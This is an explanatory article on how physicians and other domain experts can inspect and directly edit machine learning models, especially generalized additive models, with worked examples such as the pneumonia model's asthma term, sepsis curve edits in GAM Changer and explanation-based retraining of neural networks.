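# Letting domain experts edit AI models directly: methods, evidence and limits

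## What does it mean for a doctor or scientist to edit a model, and when is that oversight?

Hospitals, laboratories and courts use machine learning models to estimate risks, read images and draft documents. The people who know the subject best usually did not build the model and cannot change it, so they can only accept or reject its answers. Several methods now let these domain experts (physicians, biologists and others with professional knowledge of the subject, who need not know any machine learning) change the parts of a model that produce its answers. Researchers have tried such methods on risk scores that fit on a page and on large language models with billions of internal numbers.

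Suppose a dermatologist photographs a mole, and a model puts the chance of melanoma at 70%. The model first estimates a few properties that dermatologists have names for, such as whether the lesion is ulcerated, and then computes the risk from those. If the dermatologist thinks 70% is much too high, she can intervene in three ways. The first is an output override, in which she writes her own diagnosis in the chart and ignores the number. This leaves the model unchanged, so it will repeat the mistake. The second is a case correction. If she sees from the intermediate values that the model has mistaken a crust for an ulcer, she can set "ulcerated" to no and let the model recompute the risk for that patient only. The third is a persistent edit. If she concludes that ulceration counts for too much in everybody's score, she can lower its weight, which affects every later patient, including those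 of other doctors.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce risk, and they judge it by the harm it prevents. They separate real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one AI-written report, from systemic oversight, such as a designer retraining a model after seeing its performance drift. One person may hold several roles, but in their example the radiologist who notices a pattern of errors reports it to someone else, who changes the system. Most of the hopes and worries about direct editing arise because it removes this handover and lets clinicians change the system themselves.

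In other designs, experts review and edit what the model produces. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), 20 experienced primary care physicians reviewed cases in a purpose-built interface, edited the draft message to the patient where they saw fit, and decided whether it could be sent. Their edits changed only the message and not the AI system.

### Parameters, log-odds and AUROC

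A trained model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters (in a neural network, mostly called weights). Training chooses them. Given examples with inputs x and known answers y, and a loss function L that grows as the model's output gets further from the known answer, training looks for the parameters θ with the smallest total loss:

θ̂ = argmin over θ of Σ L(x, y; θ)

Activations are the numbers a network computes while producing a particular answer, so they vary from patient to patient, whereas parameters stay fixed. The dermatologist's "ulcerated" value is in effect a named activation, and the weight given to ulceration in the final score is a parameter.

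Many medical models add up contributions from age, blood pressure and other factors. They do this in log-odds because a sum can fall outside the 0-to-1 range of a probability. For a probability p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A 20% risk means odds of 0.25 and log-odds of about −1.39. Adding 0.69 to the log-odds doubles the odds to 0.5, which is a risk of 33%. The same addition raises a 2% risk to just under 4%. So an expert who changes a weight by a fixed amount shifts some patients' risk by 13 percentage points and others' by 2, which is easy to forget when the screen shows only log-odds.

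Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC measure how well a model separates ill patients from healthy ones. Suppose a model gives scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to three patients who turn out to be ill, and 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 to four who turn out to be healthy. A doctor who treats everyone above 0.5 catches two of the three ill patients, which is the sensitivity, and leaves three of the four healthy ones untreated, which is the specificity. If she lowers the threshold to 0.25, sensitivity rises to three out of three and specificity drops to two out of four. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly drawn ill person scores higher than a randomly drawn healthy one. Here the ill patient scores higher in nine of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with an average of 0.5 for random scoring.

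An edit can change who gets treated without changing AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores (Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki, 2024, *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*). If an edit doubles every patient's odds, AUROC stays at 0.75, even though the healthy patient who scored 0.4 now scores 0.57 and gets treated.

### Where an expert's knowledge can enter

To update a model with an expert's remark, an engineer usually has to turn the remark into something a computer can use. *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* (Chen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) sorts the ways of doing this into six categories, according to the kind of feedback and what the engineer changes. Observation-level feedback is a judgement on particular cases, such as a radiologist's labels for X-rays. Domain-level feedback is a general statement about how the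 model should behave, such as which region of the image matters. The engineer can respond to either kind by changing the dataset, the loss function or the set of parameters that training may choose from.

An engineer can often build the same expert feedback into a model in several ways. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a public official wants a project's chance of funding to rise with the population it serves. The engineer can add or remove data points until the data show that pattern. She can add a penalty to the loss L, giving L + λR, where R measures how badly the model breaks the rule and λ sets the penalty's weight. Or she can restrict the search to models that follow the rule. Only the restriction guarantees that the final model follows it; changing the data or adding a penalty makes this more likely.

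Direct editing is a domain-level change to a model's parameters. The expert sets the parameters herself, which leaves exactly one permitted model and requires no retraining. Chen and colleagues expect this to work for simple, transparent model classes such as generalized additive models, whose predictions are sums of separate curves, one for each input. They also imagine a lawyer who reviews a model that predicts reoffending and can offer only "a general sense of what the model should not do". If the lawyer has time, she can answer a series of paired comparisons from which an engineer works out a constraint. If she has less time and the model is simple enough, they suggest letting her try editing it directly. Editing can suit a busy expert because labelling enough cases to retrain a network is slow.

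Two kinds of intervention, case corrections and steering, fall outside this scheme because they do not change the trained model. Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs. It lasts as long as the setting stays on, so if an operator leaves it on for every user, it acts like a persistent edit even though the model's parameters have not changed.

| Intervention | What changes | Which cases |
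|---|---|---|
| Output override | The answer in the chart or report | One |
| Case correction | An intermediate value, after which the model recomputes | One |
| Steering | Activations during a run | All cases while the setting is on |
| New or relabelled data | The dataset, and the parameters through retraining | All later cases |
| Penalty or constraint | The loss function or the permitted parameters, then retraining | All later cases |
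| Direct edit | The parameters themselves | All later cases |

The rows overlap. If a hospital stores its doctors' overrides and a developer later trains on them, each override contributes a little to a persistent change in the model. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) explores this with simulated edits to AI-drafted hospital notes, so clinicians had to judge whether colleagues might plausibly have made them. They generally thought so, but checking alone took 22.5 hours for 75 judgements, or 18 minutes each.

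### Four tests for an edit

Being able to change a model does not by itself make someone a good overseer. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to do the job. They include adjusting parameters among the ways an overseer may exert influence, so editing can be part of oversight. But editing tools mainly add causal power. The practical questions about an edit are whether the expert finds the error, whether the change fixes it, whether behaviour that was already correct stays the same, and whether other people can review and reverse the change.

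Finding a model's errors is hard, even for specialists. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 ear specialists and trainees diagnosed 100 images alone, then again three months later with a model's suggestions. The clinician's first diagnosis differed from the model's in 499 of the 1,300 readings. Clinicians then adopted the model's suggestion in 395 of those readings and were right in 95.9% of them. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in 33 (31.7%). Junior residents did worst, with 8 correct out of 48 rejections, but even professors were right in only 11 out of 26.

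The rejections were still useful. The model misread 5 of the 100 images, so the 13 clinicians saw 65 wrong suggestions in total, and they successfully rejected 33 of them. The conditions also made it hard to object. Clinicians saw only the model's labels, without confidence scores or highlighted regions, and spent a median of three seconds on an image. Yi and colleagues had kept only images on which two experienced otologists agreed, which probably removed many of the cases where an objection is most useful.

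Sometimes a clinician doesn't object when a model is wrong. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant built on GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, with 13 family physicians. Overall, the share of consultations in which the physician's top three diagnoses included the correct one rose from 62.3% to 74.6% with the assistant. But when the assistant was wrong, physicians' first diagnosis matched its error in 55.8% of consultations where they could see its suggestion, compared with 38.8% where it was hidden. This difference was not statistically significant (P = .09), so it is only weak evidence of overreliance. Showing experts the model's intermediate values might help them notice errors, but it might not, since Gaube and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations did not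 produce reliable intervention.

Even when an expert has found a real error, editing the model may do nothing. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to influence a system, such as a stop button that doesn't work. A setting labelled "ulcerated" is a pseudo-option if the network doesn't use it to produce its answer. Other edits work, but only weakly. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) reports an attempt to put an expert's way of judging into a language model by weight editing, a targeted change to a few parameters. The edits made small, useful shifts but often worked poorly when the expert's judgement was far from the model's, which is when an expert would most want to edit.

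The dermatologist found a real error, but she could do damage by fixing the wrong part of the model. The model had mistaken a crust for an ulcer. If she responds by lowering the weight of ulceration, this patient and others with crusts will get more accurate scores, but the model will underrate patients who do have ulcers. Overall accuracy can hide this side effect, because an edit that corrects 20 answers and spoils 15 shows up as a gain of 5.

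To review and reverse an edit, people need a record of what changed, who changed it and why, along with a copy of the earlier model. Regulators have their own requirements for some of this. Restoring the old model does not undo decisions people made with the edited one.

### One edit, many patients

The best argument for editing a model is that someone needs to catch a repeated mistake only once for a persistent edit to correct it. If a model makes the same mistake on 1,000 patients and clinicians override it half the time, 500 wrong answers remain. An edit can also correct faulty reasoning that hasn't yet produced a wrong answer. A model might classify a melanoma correctly while relying on the ink mark a surgeon drew beside it. No one would object to that answer, but the model may be wrong about the next patient who has ink and no melanoma, or melanoma and no ink. Medicine's best-known example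 is a pneumonia model that counted asthma as a sign of lower risk.

Persistent edits can also repeat an expert's mistakes. Of the 104 rejections in the study by Yi and colleagues, 71 ended in a wrong diagnosis. Each of those overrides affected one reading, but as a persistent edit it would have applied the same mistake to every similar ear afterwards. Nobody proposes editing a model on the basis of a three-second glance, and an edit, unlike an override in a busy clinic, can wait for a colleague to check it against past cases. Still, the figures suggest that a single expert's disagreement with an accurate model is weak evidence that the model needs changing.

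A single faulty model can affect many patients, as happened with QRISK2, a heart-risk calculator in software used by English general practitioners. No clinician had edited it. Another company had developed the calculator, and according to the software's supplier, some clinical codes were already missing before it went into the software. Errors in matching the calculator's codes to the software's own coding system added to the problem. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP "fixed" but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) put the number of affected patients at 260,000 to 270,000, about 100 in each of 2,600 practices, with errors possibly going back to 2009. The supplier disabled and repaired the tool, but general practitioners then had to review each affected patient. The regulator, MHRA (2016), judged the overall risk low, and most scores had changed too little to alter treatment, so the harm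 was probably small. Still, the error remained for up to seven years, even though thousands of doctors could see the calculator's scores and were free to override them.

### Judging interpretability by what it allows

Editing a large neural network depends on interpretability, the research field that tries to explain what happens inside such networks. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that the field should judge its work by the decisions and interventions it makes possible. They grade a finding on concreteness (how exactly it specifies an action) and validation (how well someone has tested that the action helps). They want interpretability methods compared with prompting (writing better instructions) and fine-tuning (training the model a little further on chosen examples), and they object to comparing the methods only with each other, which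 they call "grading on a curve". Prompting and fine-tuning are simpler, and on AxBench, a benchmark the paper cites, they often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. Orgad and colleagues also ask that interventions be specific, so that unrelated behaviour stays the same on standard tests.

Judging research by its usefulness is a demanding standard, and the right one for a hospital. A physician who wants a model to stop confusing two drugs has no reason to care whether the fix changes the model's internals or adds a sentence to its instructions. The main objection is that nobody can tell in advance which basic research will turn out to be useful. Orgad and colleagues accept this, and ask only that the field keep track of usefulness, not that every paper demonstrate it.

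Orgad and colleagues give several reasons why so little interpretability research has reached practice. Journals and conferences accept papers that offer only a new method, and reviewers may dismiss an application as mere engineering. Many experiments use small models and toy tasks, such as predicting a single next word, while real use involves whole documents. Comparisons with simpler alternatives are often missing. Few people outside the field know model internals well enough to use the tools, which rules out most physicians. When Orgad and colleagues list who can act on interpretability findings, they assign changes to the model mainly to developers and researchers, while domain experts validate its reasoning and refine their own workflows. The main exception is the concept bottleneck model, such as the dermatologist's, which computes its answer from named concepts that the expert can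 adjust.

The last obstacle is that most of these methods need access to the model's weights and activations, which the owners of the most capable models often keep private. A hospital that uses such a model only through a vendor's interface cannot read or change the activations, so its doctors can only reword the request or override the answer.

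## How does an expert edit a model simple enough to read in full?

A generalized additive model (GAM) avoids most of these obstacles, because a hospital can hold the whole model and a doctor can look at every part of it. For a patient with features x₁ to xₖ (age, temperature and so on), it adds up one curve per feature:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Here p is the predicted probability, β₀ is a constant called the intercept, and each f is a shape function, which gives the amount that each value of its feature adds to or subtracts from the log-odds. Every f is a straight line in ordinary logistic regression, but it can bend or jump in a GAM.

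The explainable boosting machine, a popular kind of GAM, divides each feature into narrow ranges (bins) and stores one score per bin, so each shape function works as a lookup table. Training cycles through the features thousands of times, adjusting one shape function slightly at each step to reduce the remaining error. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a system for studying gene sequences, fits models of this kind with ten features, so ten graphs show everything such a model does.

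An expert edits the model by changing the scores in some of the bins. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) notes that each feature enters only one term, independently of the others. If a doctor raises the score for a temperature of 104°F by 0.3, the log-odds of every patient with that temperature rise by exactly 0.3, and all the other curves stay the same. Training also shifts each curve so that its average over the training patients is zero, and moves the difference into the intercept. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) points out that an expert can therefore delete a whole curve without raising or lowering predictions overall.

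Many GAMs are harder to read because they include a few terms that depend on two features, such as age and blood pressure, which people have to read from a heat map. *BAM* (2026) argues that these two-feature terms tend to become too complex to check against knowledge of the subject, and proposes restricting them to a simple formula. Size can make a GAM hard to read too. Caruana and colleagues also trained a hospital readmission model with more than 4,000 terms. Instead of going through them all, they explained the model's predictions for three patients, using the six terms that added most to each patient's risk.

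### The asthma term

In the mid-1990s, a large American project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals would admit the high-risk patients and send the others home with antibiotics and a request to call if they didn't feel better (Caruana, 2017). Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But another system in the project, which produced readable rules, had learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others.

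In the data, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often. Caruana and colleagues attribute this to effective treatment in intensive care, where hospitals usually sent these patients directly. The model had estimated each patient's risk given the care that such patients usually received, but a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know the risk if the patient goes home. A hospital that followed the model would have withheld the care that made asthma patients look safe. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same care.

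The project's researchers knew several ways to fix the asthma pattern in the neural networks, such as retraining them without the asthma feature, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, for instance, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. They chose logistic regression, which had learned the same asthma pattern but stored it in a single weight that they could set to zero or make positive.

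Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GAM with ten added two-feature terms on 14,199 patients from the old project. It reached an AUROC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, and asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) measured these effects in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, using data on pneumonia patients in 78 American hospitals in the late 1980s. Asthma was associated with 20% lower odds of death, chronic lung disease with 18% lower, and a history of chest pain with more than 30% lower.

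Cutting the odds by 20% changes the log-odds by −0.22. If one patient in ten has asthma, shifting the curve so that it averages zero across patients splits this change into about −0.20 for patients with asthma and +0.02 for everyone else. Suppose an 82-year-old woman with asthma and pneumonia arrives breathing fast. All the numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Contribution to log-odds | Original model | Asthma term removed | Asthma redrawn as a danger |
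|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −2.20 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Age 82 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Fast breathing | +0.60 | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| All other features | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Asthma | −0.20 | 0 | +0.20 |
| Total | −1.50 | −1.30 | −1.10 |
| Predicted risk of death | 18.2% | 21.4% | 25.0% |

If the hospital admits everyone above 20%, it would send her home under the original model and admit her under either edited version. Removing the term also slightly changes predictions for people without asthma. An otherwise identical patient without asthma goes from 21.8% to 21.4%.

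Removing the term only leaves asthma out of the model's predictions. The data can't be used to estimate how dangerous asthma would be without intensive care, because almost all of these patients received it. Anyone who redraws the term as +0.20 therefore has to get that figure from outside the data.

### Editing curves with a mouse

Changing a GAM's scores used to require writing code. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a free browser-based tool designed to let doctors and other domain experts do it themselves. The user loads a trained model and a sample of patients, picks a feature, and drags a box around part of its curve. She can then move that part up or down, join its two ends with a straight line (interpolation), flatten it to the score at one edge, or delete it, which sets its scores to zero.

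She can also force the selected part to keep rising. For this the tool uses isotonic regression, which finds the smallest change that puts the scores in order. If s_b is the old score in bin b and n_b is the number of patients in that bin, it picks new scores s′_b that minimise

Σ n_b (s′_b − s_b)², subject to s′₁ ≤ s′₂ ≤ s′₃ ≤ …

Suppose four neighbouring bins have scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, and the middle two contain 30 and 10 patients. Only the middle two are out of order, so isotonic regression replaces both with their weighted average, 0.45, and leaves the outer scores unchanged. Interpolation would produce 0.2, 0.33, 0.47 and 0.6, regardless of the original middle scores.

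After each change, GAM Changer recalculates the model's accuracy for all the loaded patients, for those in the selected region, or for a subgroup such as women. Another panel compares the selected patients with everybody else on every other feature and lists the biggest differences first, so the user can see who else her edit will affect. The tool saves every edit with a time and a note, and she can return to any earlier version. She must review and confirm each edit before saving the final model.

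A physician on the team used the tool to edit a model that predicts whether a child will receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The data covered 26,564 children at a large hospital, and the model's AUROC was 0.865. Its temperature curve had a peak at about 96°F that made no physiological sense, so the physician interpolated across it. The predicted risk also dipped slightly between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors had given medicine for the fever and were waiting to see if it worked. The physician flattened the dip out of concern that it would make sick children look healthier than they were, and said that "taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer."

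Choosing the tool also took medical knowledge. Risk fluctuated for children who were breathing faster than normal. A straight line would have removed the fluctuations, but also a plateau at moderately fast breathing rates, which are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis who don't need sepsis treatment. The physician chose isotonic regression because it kept most of the plateau.

Other edits depended on what the physician valued. The model gave lower risk scores to children with extremely low blood pressure. Only 19 of the 5,000 children loaded into the tool had readings that low, and most of those readings were probably errors. The physician raised the scores anyway, preferring false alarms to missed cases of sepsis. Wang and colleagues say they would edit differently for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm.

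The edits to the sepsis model are hard to judge because the model was trained to predict the treatment that children received. The dip at 103°F may have been a correct prediction of what doctors do. The edit moved the curve closer to what one physician thinks they should do, and hospital records of past treatment can't be used to determine whether that is better.

The team then edited the pneumonia model, using the same 14,199 patients as Caruana and colleagues. A machine learning researcher made the changes after discussing them with a physician and two other researchers. The model's predicted risk fell sharply for patients over 100, perhaps because there were so few of them, or because people who live that long are unusually resilient. The team had no good evidence that these patients were safer, so they raised their scores to match those of slightly younger patients. They also smoothed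 a sudden jump between ages 86 and 87 and removed the asthma term. They call the asthma edit conservative, because one could argue that asthma should raise the score.

The edit for the oldest patients lowered accuracy by 0.0004 across the loaded sample of 5,000 patients. That is two people, both survivors whom the edited model now classed as likely to die. But the edit affected only 28 people in the sample, and two is 7% of them. For this reason the tool also reports accuracy for the selected patients. Even that figure is a weak test, because all 5,000 patients came from the data used to train the model.

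Wang and colleagues did not measure whether patients did better with an edited model, or run a controlled comparison of edited and unedited models. They planned to adapt the sepsis model for use in a large hospital and monitor it there. They argue that performance in real use matters more than accuracy on old records. They are right, but without measurements from real use, the case for these edits rests on the judgement of the people who made them.

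### Seven data scientists and one loan model

Wang and colleagues also tested the tool with seven data scientists, mostly from finance and healthcare, who each spent about an hour on a model of loan repayment. All seven gave it the top score for enjoyment, and they rated its ease of use 6.14 out of 7 on average. The researchers had recruited them through the web page of a GAM software library, so they already knew this type of model. The researchers didn't assess whether the edits were good.

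At work, all of them had seen curves that contradicted common sense, and most were already changing their models by other means. One retrained the model with different settings until the curves looked right. Lenders have a legal reason to do this, because American rules require them to explain a refusal to the applicant, and the explanation will be strange if the curve is.

They disagreed about when and how to edit. In the loan model, applicants with almost no debt got worse scores than those with a little more. Five of the seven thought this made sense, since people with no debt may have little experience of repaying loans. Two of those five raised the scores anyway. One wanted a consistent trend and expected other features, such as the number of open accounts, to capture inexperience. The other did not want the model to penalize people for having no debt. A third was uncomfortable with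 the change and would have asked a finance expert first. A fourth kept the pattern and only smoothed small bumps.

People who agreed about the facts still made different edits because they wanted different things from the model. One participant thought retraining was more "objective" than changing a curve by hand. Another worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". GAM Changer's edit history would show such a change, but it doesn't determine who should approve it.

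### Where a removed effect can remain

An expert can change one curve alone, but patients' features tend to be correlated. Many people with asthma also have a record of wheezing or chronic lung disease, and the pneumonia model has a separate term for each. Chronic lung disease reduces the odds by 18% in the model, which is about −0.20 in log-odds. If the 82-year-old woman also had chronic lung disease, she would still be below the 20% line after the asthma term was deleted, and would go home.

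Caruana and colleagues suspected that chronic lung disease and chest pain looked protective for the same reason as asthma, and thought both terms should probably be removed too if an investigation confirmed this. The edits Wang and colleagues describe for this model cover only age and asthma.

It is safer to train a model with a suspicious feature and delete its term afterwards than to retrain without the feature, which can make the problem harder to see. If an engineer drops the asthma column and retrains the model, the curves for correlated features change, as Caruana and colleagues warn, and some may take over part of the asthma effect. Wheezing might then appear to protect patients more than before. Deleting the asthma term after training avoids this because the other curves were fitted while asthma had its own curve, and they stay the same.

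Some developers impose medical knowledge before training instead. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* describes a model, built from decision trees, that cannot lower a patient's predicted risk when creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear, rises. A rule like this prevents a mistake that someone anticipated. It wouldn't have helped anyone discover the asthma problem, and the model can still pick up the same effect through correlated features that have no rule.

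An unwanted effect can also remain in a two-feature term. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, edited a model of where the ground slid sideways in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. The model had five single-feature curves and ten two-feature terms. At one site near a river, the term that combined distance to the river with strength of shaking lowered the log-odds of sliding by 3.7, although strong shaking beside a river should make sliding more likely. Correcting the two single-feature curves would have left that −3.7 in place. Hsiao and colleagues therefore built a replacement term by adding the two corrected curves together, and used it wherever the original term differed too much from it. This changed the term's contribution at that site to +3.2.

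### Four hours with 85 curves

The most detailed account of doctors going through a whole GAM comes from University Hospital Münster in Germany. In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (2022), Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues trained a model on 15,589 intensive care stays to predict which patients would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving. They limited the model to 80 single-feature curves and 5 two-feature terms so that people could inspect all of it. Two senior physicians, one from the wards and one who ran the department's data systems, then went through it with its developer.

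They took four hours, or about three minutes per function. They found problems with 33 of the 85 functions and removed 18, including all 5 two-feature terms. Unlike users of GAM Changer, they did not redraw any functions. The most common problem, found in 17 functions, was that nobody could work out what the function meant. Thirteen contradicted medical knowledge and 8 reflected quirks in how the hospital had collected its data, with some functions in more than one group. The team also looked for functions that reproduced disparities in health care and found none.

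Five of the removed curves concerned a blood-clotting time. One of them gave a lower risk to patients whose highest clotting time over the previous three days was between 82.5 and 115.5 seconds. The team recognised from the distribution of values that the hospital had changed its measurement procedure in 2019. The curve reflected the old procedure for heart surgery patients and would not apply to new patients. Finding this fault required knowing how the hospital measured clotting, because nothing in general medical knowledge rules the curve out.

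The team had more trouble with the other curves. Most looked odd in some way, so the physicians removed one only if the problem was clear and affected many patients. Hegselmann and colleagues expect that another team would set a different threshold for removal. The physicians also found it unnatural to consider one feature at a time, since on the ward they look at a patient's measurements together and over a longer period.

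Team members also tended to make up explanations for curves without clear evidence. When a curve was especially hard to interpret, they were more inclined to trust that the algorithm had found something real. Both habits can leave bad curves in the model, because a doctor can think of a reason for almost any bump and may trust the algorithm when she can't.

An expert who suspects that treatment explains a pattern can check the records for that treatment. In three decades of intensive care data from one hospital, Lengerich and colleagues found that the risk of death fell once blood sodium rose above 150 mEq/L, a dangerously high level. They suspected treatment, and the most recent records showed that doctors gave more water and electrolytes to patients above that level. This is much better evidence than a plausible story, though it doesn't prove that treatment caused the fall. It also gives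 a reason to keep the unedited curve, since patients with slightly lower sodium may benefit from the same care.

Whether the inspection in Münster improved the predictions depends on the starting point. Besides AUROC, Hegselmann and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which they consider more informative when few patients have the outcome. Precision is the share of flagged patients who are readmitted or die, and recall is another name for sensitivity. Only 5.7% of stays ended in readmission or death, so random scoring would give a PR-AUC of about 0.06.

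| Model | AUROC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 80 single-feature curves | 0.681 | 0.130 |
| The same, plus 5 two-feature terms | 0.646 | 0.113 |
| After the team removed 18 functions | 0.680 | 0.119 |

Removing 13 single-feature curves seems to have made little measurable difference to performance. Hegselmann and colleagues say in their discussion that inspection improved performance, and the final version does score better on both measures than the model the team inspected. But adding the two-feature terms had made that model worse than the 80 curves alone. Compared with those curves, the final version has almost the same AUROC and a lower PR-AUC, and the PR-AUC figures vary more between time periods (by about 0.02) than between models. The final model still performed about as well as a far more complex one that used all 1,423 available features (0.665 and 0.123). The doctors could therefore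 remove what they distrusted with little or no loss of accuracy, which is useful even if the predictions didn't improve.

### Edited curves against the originals

There appears to be no study from 2025 or 2026 in which clinicians edit a GAM and then test the result. The recent comparisons come from earth science, and their results are mixed.

In the Christchurch study, editing lowered accuracy on test sites from 0.80 to 0.75 and AUROC from 0.88 to 0.80. The edits corrected 56 wrong predictions but made 109 correct ones wrong, mostly by predicting slides where the ground had not moved. One of these was the riverside site, which the original model had correctly predicted would not slide. Hsiao and colleagues argue that the original model was right for the wrong reason. Shallow groundwater normally makes sliding more likely, but only 21 training sites had very shallow groundwater, and only 2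 of those had slid. Something the model had no data on, such as soil type, had probably protected the others. Hsiao and colleagues accept the lower accuracy in return for a model that agrees with physics.

The same defence works better for asthma. The asthma pattern depends on doctors treating asthma patients as urgent cases, so it breaks down once a hospital uses the model to decide whom to admit. But the soil under Christchurch stays the same whatever a model predicts, so the model with the "unphysical" curves might well still be more accurate for the next earthquake there. The edited model might be more accurate in a city with different soil, but Hsiao and colleagues tested both models only on Christchurch, so their results don't show whether it would be.

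Mitchell, Ver Hoef and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*, edited a model to adapt it to a slightly different task: finding overshooting tops, the domes that form above severe storms, in satellite images. They lacked labels for these, so they trained a GAM to detect convection, the rising air that produces them, and then adjusted two of its three single-feature curves towards overshooting tops. One edit flattened a spike that made some dark areas look like storms. The model's skill score, which compares it with random forecasting, rose from 0.119 to 0.216. It detected 14.4% of the labelled pixels, up from 7.0%, while precision fell from 0.519 to 0.487.

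These scores still measure how well the model finds convection, which it was no longer meant to do, and Mitchell and colleagues don't regard them as the best way to judge the model. They also found that tuning the curves too finely hurt performance. They recommend making a first round of edits using only the training data, then checking them on separate data, and never making a major change because of a single image.

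## Can an expert retrain a neural network by correcting its explanations?

A neural network that analyses photographs of moles has millions of weights, and none of them stands for ulceration or ink, so a dermatologist has no curves to redraw. But she can look at an explanation of a single answer, such as a heat map that colours the parts of the photograph that most influenced it. If the colour lies on the surgeon's ink rather than the mole, she can mark the ink as irrelevant, and several methods can then retrain the network using her mark. This edit persists, but she doesn't choose which weights change or by how much.

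The approach grew out of interactive machine learning, in which a person trains a model in many quick rounds. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Fails and Olsen, 2003) described the basic loop of training a classifier, looking at its results, correcting them and training it again. Fails and Olsen's tool, Crayons, let people build image classifiers by painting. To make a skin detector, a user painted over some skin and some background, saw where the classifier went wrong, and painted there too. Users corrected only the classifier's answers, and Crayons did not explain its mistakes.

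*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes EluciDebug, a prototype that lets users correct the reasons for its predictions. It sorts messages into folders such as hockey and baseball and displays the words behind each choice. If a user could only move Bob's message about hockey to the hockey folder, the program might learn to associate the folder with Bob rather than with the topic. In EluciDebug, she can adjust the importance of the word "hockey" itself. Participants understood EluciDebug 52% better than users of a conventional system understood theirs, and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently.

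EluciDebug uses a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies together one probability for each word. When a user adjusts a word, the change goes straight into the formula for that word's probability, so the user is editing the model itself, much as with a GAM. Kulesza and colleagues say that explanations should not make a model look simpler than it is, and that the system should always honour the user's feedback. Both requirements are hard to meet with neural networks, because a heat map leaves out most of what a network computes, and changing the heat map does nothing until someone retrains the network.

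### A penalty for using the wrong pixels

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, put the expert's marks into the loss function. For every training image n and pixel d, a number Aₙd is 1 if the expert thinks the pixel should not matter, and 0 otherwise. Training then looks for the parameters θ that minimise

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σd (Aₙd · ∂/∂xₙd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

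The first sum is the usual penalty for wrong answers. In it, ŷₙₖ is the probability the network gives class k for image n, and yₙₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, so the sum grows when the network gives the true class a low probability. The last sum penalizes large parameters, which is also common.

The middle sum is new. Its derivative measures how much the network's log-probabilities would change if pixel d became slightly brighter. Multiplying by Aₙd drops the pixels the expert left unmarked, and squaring makes increases and decreases count equally. The loss therefore rises whenever the answer is sensitive to a marked pixel. The network may still use the ink, as with any penalty in the scheme of Chen and colleagues. Ross and colleagues wanted a soft penalty because an expert's marks may be imprecise.

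They also considered rewarding sensitivity to the relevant pixels but decided against it, because nobody knows in advance how large that sensitivity should be, and in many models it should be small when the answer is clear.

Developers usually choose λ₁, the weight of the new penalty, by trying several values and keeping the one that gives the best accuracy on a validation set. But if the validation photographs also contain ink, this favours a network that uses the ink. Ross and colleagues instead recommend a value that makes the first two sums similar in size. If λ₁ is far too high, the labels have almost no effect on training and the network does no better than guessing.

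Researchers tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner of each image. In the training images the shade of the square depended on the digit, and in the test images it was random. Without the penalty, a small network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. With the squares marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on ordinary digits. This was an easy case for the expert because the researchers had added the squares themselves and knew exactly where they were.

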